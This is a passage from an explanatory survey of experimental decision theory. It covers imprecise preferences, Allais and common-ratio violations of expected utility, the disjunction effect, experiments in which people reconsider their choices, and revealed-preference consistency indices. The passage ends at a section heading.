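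For someone who cares only about average winnings, the right answer is a 60% chance of $40 and otherwise $20, since both lotteries are worth $32 on average. That answer is 20 points from the top of the path and 80 from the bottom. If she is unsure and her answer could fall almost anywhere on the path, it will probably be too low. She will then look risk-averse, because she will seem to accept a lottery worth much less than $32 in exchange for more safety.

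Now suppose the lottery gives only a 20% chance of $40. The path runs from a 20% chance of $40 and an 80% chance of $20, through $20 for certain, down to a 20% chance of $20. It is again 100 points long, but the answer with the same average winnings as the lottery is a 40% chance of $20, which is 80 points from the top. An unsure person's answer will probably be too high, making her look as if she enjoys risk.

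Someone with no idea how to value either lottery might pick the middle of each path. She would then equate the 80% chance of $40 with a lottery worth $26, and the 20% chance of $40, which is worth $8 on average, with a lottery worth $14. In the probability triangle, the line joining the first pair has a slope of 2.5 and the line joining the second has a slope of 0.4. Expected utility requires the two slopes to be equal. Her answers show the fanning out that Machina described, even though they don't reflect any preferences.

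The model also explains violations of betweenness, the principle that a mixture of two lotteries can't be better or worse than both of them, which follows from independence. The mixture has different limits from either lottery, so an unsure person's answers can drift upwards for it.

### What Butler and Loomes found

The subjects were 89 students and staff at the University of Western Australia. About half faced problems with prizes of $40, $20 and nothing, and the rest faced the same problems with a top prize of $60. In the first stage, subjects worked along the paths, starting from the top or the bottom, and marked each comparison as a definite or a probable preference. In the second stage, they made ordinary paid choices between pairs of lotteries.

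The paid choices showed a strong common-ratio effect. Only 11 of 45 subjects chose an 80% chance of $40 over a 30% chance of $40 with $20 otherwise. But 36 of 45 chose a 20% chance of $40 over a 28% chance of $20. An expected utility maximiser would take the riskier lottery both times or neither time, because the lines joining the two lotteries in each choice have the same slope. Across both groups, 45 of the 89 subjects strictly satisfied the definition of fanning out, and two strictly satisfied that of the opposite pattern.

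Subjects also violated betweenness. In the group with the $60 prize, 21 of 44 subjects chose a 60% chance of $60 over a 90% chance of $20. When Butler and Loomes replaced the riskier lottery with a mixture of one part of the riskier lottery and two parts of the safer one, 32 of 44 chose the mixture over the safer lottery.

The answers from the first stage fit the model closely. The table shows how many points above the bottom of the path the $40 group switched, on average, between the lottery and the path. It also shows where two expected utility maximisers would switch, one who cares only about average winnings and a more cautious one whose indifference lines have slope 2.

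| Lottery | Average winnings only | Cautious, slope 2 | Average subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $40 | 80 | 60 | 35 |
| 60% chance of $40 | 60 | 30 | 37 |
| 40% chance of $40 | 40 | 20 | 34 |
| 20% chance of $40 | 20 | 10 | 29 |

An expected utility maximiser's switching point should move a long way down the path as the chance of $40 falls, but the average subject's switching point hardly moved. The range over which subjects were less than sure also stayed in nearly the same place, and was always 21 to 23 points wide out of 100. In the group with the $60 prize, it was 25 to 28 points wide.

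These results suggest that people partly used the limits of the path to find their answers. But a person with stable preferences that fan out would produce the same switching points, and Butler and Loomes acknowledge that some rank-dependent models fit the pattern. They prefer their own explanation because it is simpler and covers both kinds of preference reversal. They admit that their model is loosely specified and that they don't yet know how to apply it to decisions with more than three payoffs.

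In the paid choices, it's less obvious what would bias a subject's answer, because she is choosing between two lotteries rather than searching along a path. She may imagine the range of alternatives anyway, or she may have learned to do so in the first stage, which every subject had already completed. The same stable preferences may also have produced both sets of answers.

This explanation differs from Levi's. In Levi's account, an undecided agent has a set of permissible utility functions, and her definite preferences obey independence. That set gives her a range of slopes in the triangle, which should be the same for every lottery. But on average, subjects were unsure about slopes from 2.65 to 3.70 for the 80% chance of $40, and from 0.46 to 0.98 for the 20% chance. These ranges don't overlap. At a slope of 2, the average subject would definitely prefer the safer lottery in the first case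 and definitely prefer the riskier one in the second, which violates independence without any indecision.

Averaging people's switching points, however, can produce indifference lines that fan out even when no individual's do. Suppose one person's indifference lines all have a slope of 0.5 and another's all have a slope of 5, so each person satisfies expected utility. Their average switching points imply a slope of 2.35 for the 80% chance of $40 and 0.91 for the 20% chance.

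The paid choices show that many individuals did fan out, so the violations weren't an illusion of this kind. But Butler and Loomes didn't report whether the individuals who fanned out were also the most unsure. Their results would look much the same if half the subjects had been unsure but consistent with expected utility, and the other half sure but inconsistent with it. The group would then have shown both imprecision and violations without either causing the other.

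### Are the people who are unsure the people who violate the theory?

In *On preference imprecision*, Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) examined whether indecision accounts for violations of expected utility. They analysed response tables from 79 people at the University of Nottingham. Each table gave an imprecision interval for a lottery and, from the paid switching point, a certainty equivalent.

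They first checked whether the intervals were meaningful, since nobody was paid for reporting them accurately. The intervals varied sensibly across lotteries. When the researchers moved a lottery's two prizes further apart but kept its average value the same, the average interval widened from £1.00 to £6.55, staying at about a quarter of the distance between the prizes. Intervals were narrower for lotteries close to certain. In the common-ratio and Allais-type problems, they covered about 15% of the distance between the best and worst prizes for lotteries nearly sure to pay a prize or nearly sure to pay nothing, and about 25% for lotteries far from certainty.

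The intervals were also stable. Subjects valued fourteen of the lotteries twice, with other tasks in between. The average interval grew for seven lotteries and shrank for the other seven, and only one change was statistically significant. If the imprecision came only from unfamiliarity with the task, the intervals should have shrunk with practice.

Imprecision was related to how much people changed their valuations. Across the fourteen lotteries, average interval width accounted for 82% of the variation in how unstable the valuations were. Some of this might be due to the lotteries themselves, since a wide gap between prizes could make people both unsure and erratic. When Cubitt and colleagues looked at individuals and controlled for lottery features, an interval £1 wider was associated with a change in valuation about 11p larger. This association was statistically significant but small,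 and all the variables together explained only about a tenth of the variation in how much individuals changed their valuations.

To measure violations, the researchers then ranked each person's lotteries by her certainty equivalents, so that violations and imprecision were on the same money scale. If they had measured violations through choices, finding no link between imprecision and violations might have meant only that people answer choice questions and valuation questions differently.

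These rankings clearly showed the familiar patterns. In the common-ratio problem, 79% of subjects valued a sure £22.50 above an 80% chance of £30, but only 31% valued a 25% chance of £22.50 above a 20% chance of £30. These two problems belonged to a series of five, with two problems between them and one with even smaller chances. The researchers used a similar series of five for the Allais-type problem. For each step along a series, they recorded whether a person's ranking switched from the safer lottery to the riskier one or the other way round. Either switch violates expected utility.

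Next, they used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a switch change with imprecision. They measured imprecision in three ways: a person's average interval over all the lotteries she valued, her widest interval among the four lotteries in the step, and her average interval over those four. The table gives the p-value for each regression, the probability of finding an association at least that strong if none existed.

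| Problem and step | Average over all lotteries | Widest of the four | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allais-type, 1 to 2 | 0.193 | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Allais-type, 2 to 3 | 0.968 | 0.331 | 0.425 |
| Allais-type, 3 to 4 | 0.416 | 0.896 | 0.208 |
| Allais-type, 4 to 5 | 0.139 | 0.329 | 0.142 |
| Common-ratio, 1 to 2 | 0.604 | 0.302 | 0.885 |
| Common-ratio, 2 to 3 | 0.074 | 0.018 | 0.037 |
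| Common-ratio, 3 to 4 | 0.454 | 0.984 | 0.669 |
| Common-ratio, 4 to 5 | 0.169 | 0.120 | 0.120 |

Only two of the 24 results are significant at the 0.05 level, and chance alone would produce about one. Both come from the same step of the common-ratio series, where the chances fall from 95% and 76% to 75% and 60%. At that step, each extra pound of average imprecision raised the odds of a switch by about 32%. The link remained significant in five of the six versions that controlled for how erratic each person's valuations were. There was no sign of a link at the first step of the series, where the safer option stops being certain.

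The test of betweenness gave an even stranger result. Subjects valued a series of lotteries that were all mixtures of the same two, so under expected utility the valuations should rise steadily, fall steadily or stay the same. Of the 39 subjects, 35 broke this rule at least once. Imprecision was related to the violations in only one part of the series, and there the more imprecise subjects broke the rule less often. Each extra pound of imprecision cut the odds of a violation by about a third.

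Cubitt and colleagues conclude that imprecision is real and related to changes in people's valuations, but isn't a main cause of the violations. This is a fair reading, but each regression used only about 40 people. By a rough calculation, the regressions had a good chance of detecting a link only if an increase of one standard deviation in a person's average imprecision (about £1.60) more than doubled the odds of a switch. Random errors in the intervals people reported would also make any real link look weaker than it is.

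A defender of the imprecision account could add that almost nobody in the study was precise. In the sessions with the common-ratio lotteries, even the most precise subject had an average interval of £1.76, so the researchers were comparing fairly unsure people with very unsure people. If a little imprecision is enough for the limits of the range to influence someone's answers, being twice as unsure might not make her much more likely to violate the theory. This reply would save the account but remove its most obvious testable prediction about individuals.

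The test is less decisive for Levi's theory, in which violations depend on whether a person's range of utilities includes the threshold, such as 10/11 in the Allais problem. A narrow range around 0.91 includes it, but a wide range from 0.5 to 0.85 doesn't. Wider ranges are more likely to include the threshold, so we should still expect some link between width and violations, though it could be weak. A better test would compare each person's range with the threshold for each problem, rather than compare wide ranges with narrow ones.

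In some later experiments, people reported how confident they were in each decision, and violations of expected utility tended to go with low confidence. This looks more favourable to the indecision account, but people can lack confidence because they can't rank the options, because the options are nearly equal in value, or because they suspect they have misunderstood the question. Low confidence therefore rules out only the explanation that the violations reflect fully settled and carefully considered preferences.

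Imprecision might also explain why people often demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Someone who is unsure whether a mug is worth $4 or $7 to her might refuse to pay more than $4 for it and refuse to sell it for less than $7. The usual rival explanation is loss aversion, which means that people dislike losing things more than they like gaining them. According to Cubitt and colleagues, two studies from the 1990s found little evidence that imprecision explains the gap. Lewandowski, Woźny and Jakubczyk (2026), in *Loss aversion or preference imprecision?*, have since designed an experiment that separates the part of the gap due to imprecision from the part due to loss aversion. No comparable method yet separates imprecision from a taste for certainty in the Allais effect.

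### Waiting for news that won't change the decision

So far, the supposed indecision has been about the value of prizes or lotteries. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992) studied people who seem to know what they want in each case but can't decide when they don't know which case they are in.

They asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer expired the next day, but they could pay $5 to keep it open for another day. One group read that they had passed the exam, another that they had failed, and a third that they would get the result during the extra day.

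| Answer | Passed | Failed | Result unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the holiday | 54% | 57% | 32% |
| Don't buy it | 16% | 12% | 7% |
| Pay $5 to wait | 30% | 31% | 61% |

A majority of those told they had passed the exam would buy the holiday, and so would a majority of those told they had failed, but most of those who didn't know the result would pay $5 to find out before deciding. The $5 is wasted for anyone who would buy the holiday either way. Savage's businessman, who would also buy either way, decided to buy without waiting for the election result.

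Tversky and Shafir suggest that students have good but different reasons to go on the holiday depending on whether they passed or failed. A student who has passed can treat it as a reward, and one who has failed can treat it as a consolation before retaking the exam. Neither reason clearly applies to a student who does not yet know her result, so she may have no clear reason to buy.

The table alone doesn't prove that individuals violated the sure-thing principle, because each column comes from different people. As few as 11% might have been willing to buy the holiday both after passing and after failing. A student who would buy only if she passed, or only if she failed, has good reason to wait for the result. But the shares who bought after passing and after failing were almost equal, so these two kinds of student would have to be about equally common, which would be an odd coincidence.

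In a second problem, students imagined that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could now play it again. About 69% wanted to play again if they had won, and just under 60% if they had lost. Fewer than 40% wanted to play again if they didn't yet know the result.

The holiday result, in which people pay for useless information, is the more reliable of the two because it has held up better in replication. A close replication with 890 online participants found the holiday effect at least as strong as before. On a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, the original effect was 0.22 and the new one was 0.30. The repeated-gamble effect fell from 0.26 to 0.11, and the data were consistent with no effect.

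Incomplete preferences of the kind that Levi and Dubra and colleagues describe can't produce this violation if the preferences in the two separate cases are definite, even though paying to put off a choice looks like clear evidence of indecision. Suppose a student definitely prefers buying to not buying if she has passed, and also if she has failed. Then buying has the higher utility in both cases under every permissible utility function. The expected utility of each option when she doesn't know the result is an average of its utilities in the two cases, so buying has the higher expected utility under every function and every probability of passing. She therefore isn't undecided and has no reason to pay $5 to put off the choice.

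Such a student could still be undecided if her answers in the separate cases weren't definite preferences. In the table, about 30% of the students who already knew their result would also pay $5 to wait. They had no news to wait for, so some of them may have been undecided about the holiday itself. But that indecision can't explain why the share who would pay doubled when the result was unknown.

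Tversky and Shafir's own explanation is that uncertainty makes people reluctant to think through what they would do in each case. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* supports this with the finding that people satisfy the sure-thing principle once they are made aware of their preference under each outcome. Someone whose permissible utility functions disagree about the holiday would remain undecided however carefully she went through the cases. If going through them settles the matter, she had a preference all along and had failed to work it out.

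## Asking people to reconsider their choices

If a violation of expected utility is a mistake, people should want to correct it once they see it. In the best-known example, Allais put his two problems to Savage over lunch at the 1952 Paris conference. Savage chose A over B and D over C, which violated an axiom of the theory he had come to present.

Savage later explained that he changed his mind after redrawing the options as a table of a hundred numbered tickets. He ignored tickets 12 to 100, which left him with the same choice in both problems. He preferred the smaller, certain prize, so he kept A and switched from D to C. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that he believed he had "corrected an error", although he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his first answers.

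Dietrich and colleagues accept this as a coherent way to reason oneself into obeying an axiom, but they point out that spotting a violation doesn't show which preference to correct. Savage could have become consistent by switching from A to B instead. The table only reduced two questions to one, which he still had to answer. Someone whose permissible values of v, the utility of $1 million, lie on both sides of 10/11 hasn't settled that question. Choosing D was a mistake if Savage had preferred the sure prize all along, but not if he formed that preference while looking at the table.

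### What Allais wanted to test

Allais thought a rational person could keep both answers. According to Mongin, Allais's abstract definition of rationality required only that a person order the options, use objective probabilities where they exist, and respect stochastic dominance. These conditions don't imply independence. Allais therefore also proposed an "experimental definition of rationality", which meant finding people generally agreed to be rational and observing what they choose. As Mongin reads him, such people follow general rules they are prepared to defend and don't change their minds when an opponent challenges them.

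Allais chose his rational subjects mainly by reputation, putting his questions to decision theorists. Mongin considers this dubious and would rather select them by experiment. Subjects would choose between lotteries, rate some general rules of conduct, and then choose again. Those whose final choices agreed with the rules they endorsed would count as rational. The experimenter would then check whether they obeyed the independence axiom.

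Mongin's test would misclassify Levi's undecided agent as irrational, because she accepts independence but may still choose A and D. To avoid this error, the test would also need to let her answer that she hadn't ranked the options.

### The first experiments

Kenneth MacCrimmon ran the first experiment of this kind in the 1960s, with 38 business people. They made Allais-type choices, framed as financial decisions, and then read two written answers that supposedly came from other participants. One answer used an argument based on independence to defend choices that fit expected utility, while the other defended the Allais choices by appealing to the value of certainty. Subjects wrote which answer they found better and why. After two more rounds with small variations, MacCrimmon interviewed them in person.

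Subjects moved towards independence during the interviews. But Mongin notes that MacCrimmon didn't report how many ended up with choices that matched the reasons they accepted. The interviews also made it hard to separate explanation from persuasion, since a subject could take a clarification as a hint about the right answer.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran a study without the interview. Their 29 subjects chose, read an argument against their choices, and chose again. Those who had made the Allais choices read an argument for Savage's axiom, and those who had obeyed the axiom read an argument for Allais's position. In the final round, 17 of the 29 made the Allais choices. Few had changed their answers, but the choices were hypothetical and the sample was small.

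In a second experiment, 39 other people rated the arguments before making any choices. Their ratings tended to favour Allais, but their choices clearly favoured expected utility. Slovic and Tversky couldn't reconcile the two results. Reading the arguments first may have changed how people chose, or people may not choose according to the arguments they rate highly.

The second possibility gained some support in 1979, when MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked 19 people to score general rules from 0 to 10. On average, subjects scored the rules of expected utility lower than a rule about preferring certainty. So did the ten people whose choices in problems like Allais's fully obeyed expected utility. Since most rules scored above 5, subjects may have been inclined to agree with whatever they read.

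### Choosing the rule first

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. They did not argue for any of the rules. Under the independence rule, a subject who chooses one lottery over another is then given the mixture containing her choice rather than the matching mixture containing the other. They drew the lotteries as coloured circles, so subjects judged the rule without seeing particular prizes.

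Subjects had a financial reason to answer carefully. When a rule came up for payment, the subject made a first choice, and the rule determined her second choice if she had selected it. Otherwise, she made the second choice herself. Someone who thinks certainty deserves extra weight should therefore refuse the independence rule.

To catch people who would agree to anything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule. The opposite of independence picks the mixture containing the lottery that the subject turned down. Of the subjects, 83% chose independence and 14% chose its opposite.

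Subjects then made 33 lottery choices, which the researchers had adapted from earlier studies to provoke violations. Of those who had selected independence, 75% broke it at least once. Subjects didn't obey the rules they had selected any more often than the others. Across all six rules, they broke selected rules 30% of the time and unselected rules 24% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

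In the last stage, subjects saw each conflict on one screen, with the rule, their choices and a neutral explanation of which choices would have followed from the rule. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. The table shows what they did, as a percentage of conflicts rather than of people.

| Rule | Conflicts | Left as it was | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other |
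|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% | 5% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% | 1% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% | 2% |
| Same answer to the same question | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% | 8% |

Across the six genuine rules, subjects changed their choices in 47% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by people's own standards. This conclusion is weaker for independence, where subjects were twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule, but most often did neither.

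The Allais choices break a rule called branch independence. It requires the preference between two lotteries to stay the same when a prize they share changes in both, for example from $1 million to nothing on tickets 12 to 100. Subjects changed their choices in 12 of the 22 cases where those choices conflicted with the rule, and never dropped the rule. This result favours Savage, but it comes from only one test of the rule.

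Under the rule about irrelevant alternatives, an option chosen from three should still be chosen when one of the other two is removed. Levi's two-stage agent can break this rule, since an option she doesn't choose can affect which of the others she picks. Subjects revised 78% of their violations of the rule. The experiment didn't involve choices based on security, but the result suggests that few people would defend this feature of Levi's theory.

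### Why people leave conflicts alone

Someone who is undecided and accepts independence might well leave a conflict between the rule and her choices unresolved. She can safely select the rule because it never replaces an option she prefers with a worse one, and she can break it in her own choices because she hasn't ranked the options. The 47% of conflicts that subjects left unresolved therefore look at first like evidence of indecision.

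The results for stochastic dominance undermine this. Every utility function that rises with money ranks a dominating lottery above the one it dominates, so nobody who prefers more money can be undecided between them. Yet subjects also left 49% of those conflicts unresolved. Something other than incomplete preferences must explain this, and it could equally explain the figure for independence.

Tiredness may partly explain why subjects left some conflicts alone. They left 31% alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version, subjects had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves, so they selected more rules and faced more conflicts. The share they left alone rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last. Difficulty may also matter. People revised violations of independence, branch independence and dominance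 least, and all three rules involve mixtures of lotteries.

Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the independence part of the study with 500 people online. This time 75% selected independence and 25% selected its opposite. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit the opposite rule in 31% as well. Online participants were less attentive, and those who understood the instructions less well were more likely to select the opposite rule. Even so, participants revised their choices just as often to fit a rule that makes no sense, so their revisions are weak evidence that the original choices were mistakes.

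Cognitive reflection tests use puzzles with tempting wrong answers. When their choices conflicted with independence, people who scored below average on such a test changed their choices to fit the axiom in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%. For people who scored above average, the figures were 27% and 30%. If revisions came from careful thought about the axiom, we would expect the opposite pattern. People who changed their choices also responded faster than people who dropped the axiom, which could reflect either conviction or quick deference to the axiom.

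One participant's comment suggests that some revisions settle choices people had been unsure about. This person wrote that the choices that had broken the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and all of them ended up consistent with the rule. Someone who finds a choice hard may be glad to use a rule to decide. In that case, the revision creates a preference rather than restoring an earlier one.

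### How the results depend on the design

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, re-examined the experiment rule by rule, comparing how often people revised their choices to fit each rule and to fit its opposite. They reproduced the original figures, but found a clear difference only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. They found no clear difference for independence, either in the laboratory or online.

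They then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people online. Participants who had broken a rule they selected revised an average of 21% of their violations to follow the genuine rule, compared with 7% for its opposite. The main finding therefore held for this rule, though the effect was much smaller. But 51% of participants had selected the opposite rule, so many may not have understood what they were endorsing.

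Bayle and colleagues suggest that independence may be hard to apply, so that people don't recognise a violation even when someone points it out. This is more plausible than their other suggestion, that people who violate independence are rejecting it. The data don't show such rejection, since people dropped the rule in only 16% of conflicts in the laboratory and 24% online.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design in ways that made it easier to reject a rule. They left out the opposite rules, whose presence may have made the genuine ones look better by comparison, and called the remaining rules "choice assistants". They displayed the lotteries so that subjects could see what each option would pay on the same draw, and therefore what they might regret. Subjects could revise every choice, even if they had never selected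 the rule or never broken it.

Only 40% of their 237 subjects selected branch independence, compared with 82% in the original experiment. The researchers classed a violation as a mistake if the subject ended up both endorsing the rule and obeying it, and as intentional if the subject ended up doing neither. Across four rules, about a quarter of the cases fell into one of these two classes, and 70% of those were classed as intentional. Intentional violations also significantly outnumbered mistakes for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues (2024) reported in an earlier draft that their findings also held when they analysed the data using Nielsen and Rehbeck's method.

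"Intentional" is a strong word for some of these cases. A subject who declines the rule and keeps her choices may prefer certainty, but she may also like to choose for herself, or be undecided and see no reason to replace one arbitrary choice with another. The two experiments do show that the share of people who endorse an axiom depends heavily on how the experimenter presents it.

### Showing where the choice matters

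Savage's table can help people even when no one mentions an axiom. In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, the economists Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa studied this kind of help by comparing the usual presentation of several classic problems, including Ellsberg's, with one that directed people to the cases in which their choice affected the payoff. They found that the difference in presentation accounted for much of the anomalous behaviour. People seemed to struggle to imagine themselves in a situation that hadn't happened yet, even when they knew that their choice mattered only there.

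This resembles Tversky and Shafir's explanation of why students paid to wait for an exam result that wouldn't affect their holiday plans. It supports the view that some violations occur because people don't think through the cases. Pressure from the experimenter is also a less likely explanation, since nobody tells the subjects which rule to obey.

Indecision is harder to rule out. An undecided person who sees that both Allais problems come down to the same question may give the same answer twice for that reason alone, so she would no longer violate expected utility even though she is still undecided.

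### What a revised choice can show

A person who revises a choice may be correcting an error, settling an unsettled preference, or yielding to the experimenter. Foolish control rules help to identify yielding, because someone who gives in to any rule will give in to these too. The online results pass this test for irrelevant alternatives but not for independence.

Experimenters can also test whether people revise their choices both toward Savage's axiom and away from it. Bayle and colleagues cite two larger experiments, published in 2024 and 2025, in which violations again persisted after subjects read arguments for the axiom. The 2024 experiment repeated Slovic and Tversky's design with 147 students and real payments, and each student read an argument against their own choices.

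| Choices before the argument | Students | Argument they read | Moved to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the sure-thing principle | 60 | Savage's | 32 (53%) |
| Obeyed it | 87 | Allais's | 33 (38%) |

The total number of violations hardly changed, from 60 before to 61 after. But the violations had been split fairly evenly between the usual Allais pattern and its reverse, and afterwards 50 of the 61 followed the Allais pattern. An experimenter who had shown everyone only Savage's argument would have seen about half of the violators "correct" themselves and might have concluded that they had been mistaken. That conclusion is doubtful because other students switched from consistent answers to violations. If more than a third of consistent people change their answers after seeing Allais's argument, many of those answers can't have expressed firm preferences.

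If students had changed their choices only out of obedience, the two arguments would have been about equally effective, and they weren't. The reverse of the Allais pattern looks most like a mistake, because students who began with it were especially ready to give it up and nobody has offered a good argument for it.

A person can remove the conflict by choosing A and C or by choosing B and D, and which pair she adopts is also informative. If she has a settled utility function, her choices in other problems should show whether v is above or below 10/11, and so predict which pair she will adopt. If she is undecided, her other choices won't predict it, and similar people should adopt different pairs. If she is yielding to the experimenter, she should adopt whichever pair the experimenter seems to favour.

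Another test is to ask again several weeks later, with different prizes and no reminder of the rule. Someone who understood her error should avoid it in the new problem, while someone who only gave in should return to her old pattern. Someone who was undecided and then made up her mind should also stick to her new answer, so this test can't distinguish her from someone who corrected an error. Nielsen and Rehbeck's sessions lasted about an hour and those of Herweg and colleagues about ninety minutes, so neither experiment shows whether revisions last.

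To tell whether people are correcting an error or settling an open question, the experimenter needs to know what they thought beforehand. Subjects could first say which pairs of options they can't rank, in a format that allows that answer, then make forced choices and reconsider any that conflict. If they mostly revise choices between options they had called unranked, they are probably settling open questions, but Savage's word "error" fits better if they mostly revise choices they had been sure about.

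## Measuring consistency across many choices

Someone who chooses A and D in the Allais problem has violated expected utility theory once. She may have a stable ranking of options that puts a lot of weight on certainty, or she may have no stable ranking, in which case this is one of many inconsistencies. Two choices aren't enough to tell which, so economists collect dozens of choices from each person and measure how far the whole set is from any that a stable ranking could produce.

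### Choosing from a budget

In the usual experiment, the subject spends a budget on securities that each pay off in one state of the world. Suppose a fair coin decides the state. Each unit of the first security pays one token on heads, and each unit of the second pays one token on tails. The bundle (4, 8) then gives an even chance of 4 or 8 tokens. The prices of the securities change from round to round.

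If a subject has a stable ranking and buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, she must like the one she bought at least as much. If the other bundle was strictly cheaper, she must like her purchase more, because she could have bought the other one and had money left for extra units. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of these comparisons shows she likes x at least as much as y, she never bought y when x was strictly cheaper. In 1967, the economist S. N. Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous utility function that rises with every payoff fits them all. This function ranks whole bundles and need not have the expected utility form.

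Suppose a subject makes these two purchases:

| Prices | Bundle she buys | Cost | Cost of the bundle she buys in the other row |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (4, 8) | 20 | 16 |
| (2, 1) | (8, 4) | 20 | 16 |

Each time, the other bundle was cheaper. Her first purchase implies that she prefers (4, 8) to (8, 4), and her second implies the opposite, so no utility function fits both.

Afriat proposed an efficiency index to measure the size of the breach. The analyst shrinks every budget by the same factor e and compares each purchase only with bundles that cost no more than the reduced budget. If e is above 0.8, the reduced budget is more than 16, so both comparisons stand and the conflict remains. At 0.8, the other bundle costs exactly as much as the reduced budget, so the purchases no longer show a strict preference and she could be indifferent. The index is the highest factor that removes every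 conflict, here 0.8. In *Revealing Preferences Graphically*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues interpret the shortfall from 1, here 20%, as an upper bound on the share of her wealth that she wastes through inconsistency.

Each purchase also violates stochastic dominance on its own. At prices (1, 2), she could have bought (8, 4) for 16, which gives the same even chance of 8 or 4 tokens as the bundle she chose. She could then have spent the remaining 4 on another one and a third units of each security.

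Afriat's index can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP. Suppose the first prices had been (1, 1), so that both bundles cost 12, and she had still bought (4, 8). Her choices would still violate GARP, because at prices (2, 1) she paid 20 for (8, 4) when (4, 8) cost 16. But even the smallest cut in the budgets removes the comparison at prices (1, 1), so the index is 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) warns of this problem. The index also depends on the most severe conflict, so a single mis-click can lower it a lot. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) lists several alternatives, such as the Houtman-Maks index, which is based on how many choices an analyst must discard before the rest are consistent. Afriat's index remains the most common, partly because it is easier to compute.

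### Catching a random chooser

A high score means little if someone choosing at random would also get one. If a subject picked random points on the two budget lines in the example, her purchases would conflict only one time in nine, so she would usually pass the test even if she had no preferences. A test for stochastic dominance would be better at detecting random choice, because she would buy at least one dominated bundle five times in nine.

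More budgets make conflicts more likely. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers facing 5, 10, 15, 20 or 50 budgets. With as few choices as most earlier experiments had collected, random behaviour was very likely to satisfy GARP, and consistency scores fell as the number of budgets rose. They therefore gave each human subject 50 budgets.

A large number of choices is not enough to test expected utility separately from ordering and dominance. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) simulated subjects whose choices were random but always fitted some ranking that respects dominance. More than 80% of these subjects scored above 0.9 on a test of expected utility when there were two securities, but only about 20% did when there were three.

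### Which axioms fail?

Dembo and colleagues used three securities, each with a one-in-three chance of paying. They had 168 undergraduates in California make 50 choices each, and calculated three efficiency scores for every student. Each score after the first adds a requirement, so it can't be higher than the one before.

| Test | Type of utility function that must fit the choices | Median score | Students above 0.95 |
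|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Any that rises with every payoff | 0.968 | 63% |
| Ordering and dominance | One that also respects stochastic dominance | 0.898 | 28% |
| Expected utility | One that averages the utilities of the payoffs | 0.874 | 16% |

In the earlier example with two securities, all three scores are 0.8. Someone with logarithmic utility who had 16 to spend at prices (1, 2) would buy (8, 4), which is as good to her as the (4, 8) that the subject bought. Shrinking the budgets enough to remove the conflict and the dominance violations is therefore also enough to make expected utility fit. The subject violates expected utility, but not because of a failure of independence.

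On average, the students' score for ordering and dominance was 12.5 percentage points below 1, and their expected utility score was only another 2.3 points lower. The first gap was larger than the second for 143 of the 168 students, and for 65 students the two scores were equal.

This leaves theories that relax only independence little room to improve on expected utility. Rank-dependent utility, for example, keeps ordering and dominance, so its score can't exceed the score for those two requirements, and on average it can improve on expected utility by at most 2.3 points. It does explain a few people's choices better. One student bought equal amounts of two of the three securities over a wide range of prices, which rank-dependent utility can explain but expected utility can't.

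But this result may not carry over to the Allais problem. Every security had a one-in-three chance of paying, so nobody faced the small probabilities and near-certainties that produce the Allais pattern most reliably. The index can also hide breaches of independence. If a student's worst breach of dominance costs 10% of her budget, a separate breach of independence that costs 5% may not lower her score any further. Dembo and colleagues, however, compared the students with simulated subjects who had similar dominance scores but otherwise chose at random. The simulated subjects had larger second gaps, so the test could have detected bigger departures from expected utility than the students showed.

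The budget task itself may cause many of the dominance violations. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, asked people to choose from lists of lotteries, and only 7% chose a dominated lottery in the first round and 3% in the last. They suspect the difference comes from how the experiments present the options. If so, many of the students who bought dominated bundles would have avoided the mistake in a plain choice between two lotteries.

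The same budget method works when subjects don't know all the probabilities. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed 154 people who knew that one security had a one-in-three chance of paying but not how the remaining two-thirds was divided between the others. Their choices were about as consistent with ordering, and with expected utility, as those of people who knew all the odds. But other theories could improve on expected utility by more than they could when all the odds were known. Only 29% of subjects scored above 0.9 on expected utility with equal probabilities. The share rises to 50% if each person is matched with the better of two alternatives, one that allows aversion to unknown odds and one that keeps equal probabilities but drops the expected utility form.

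### Why a low score doesn't reveal indecision

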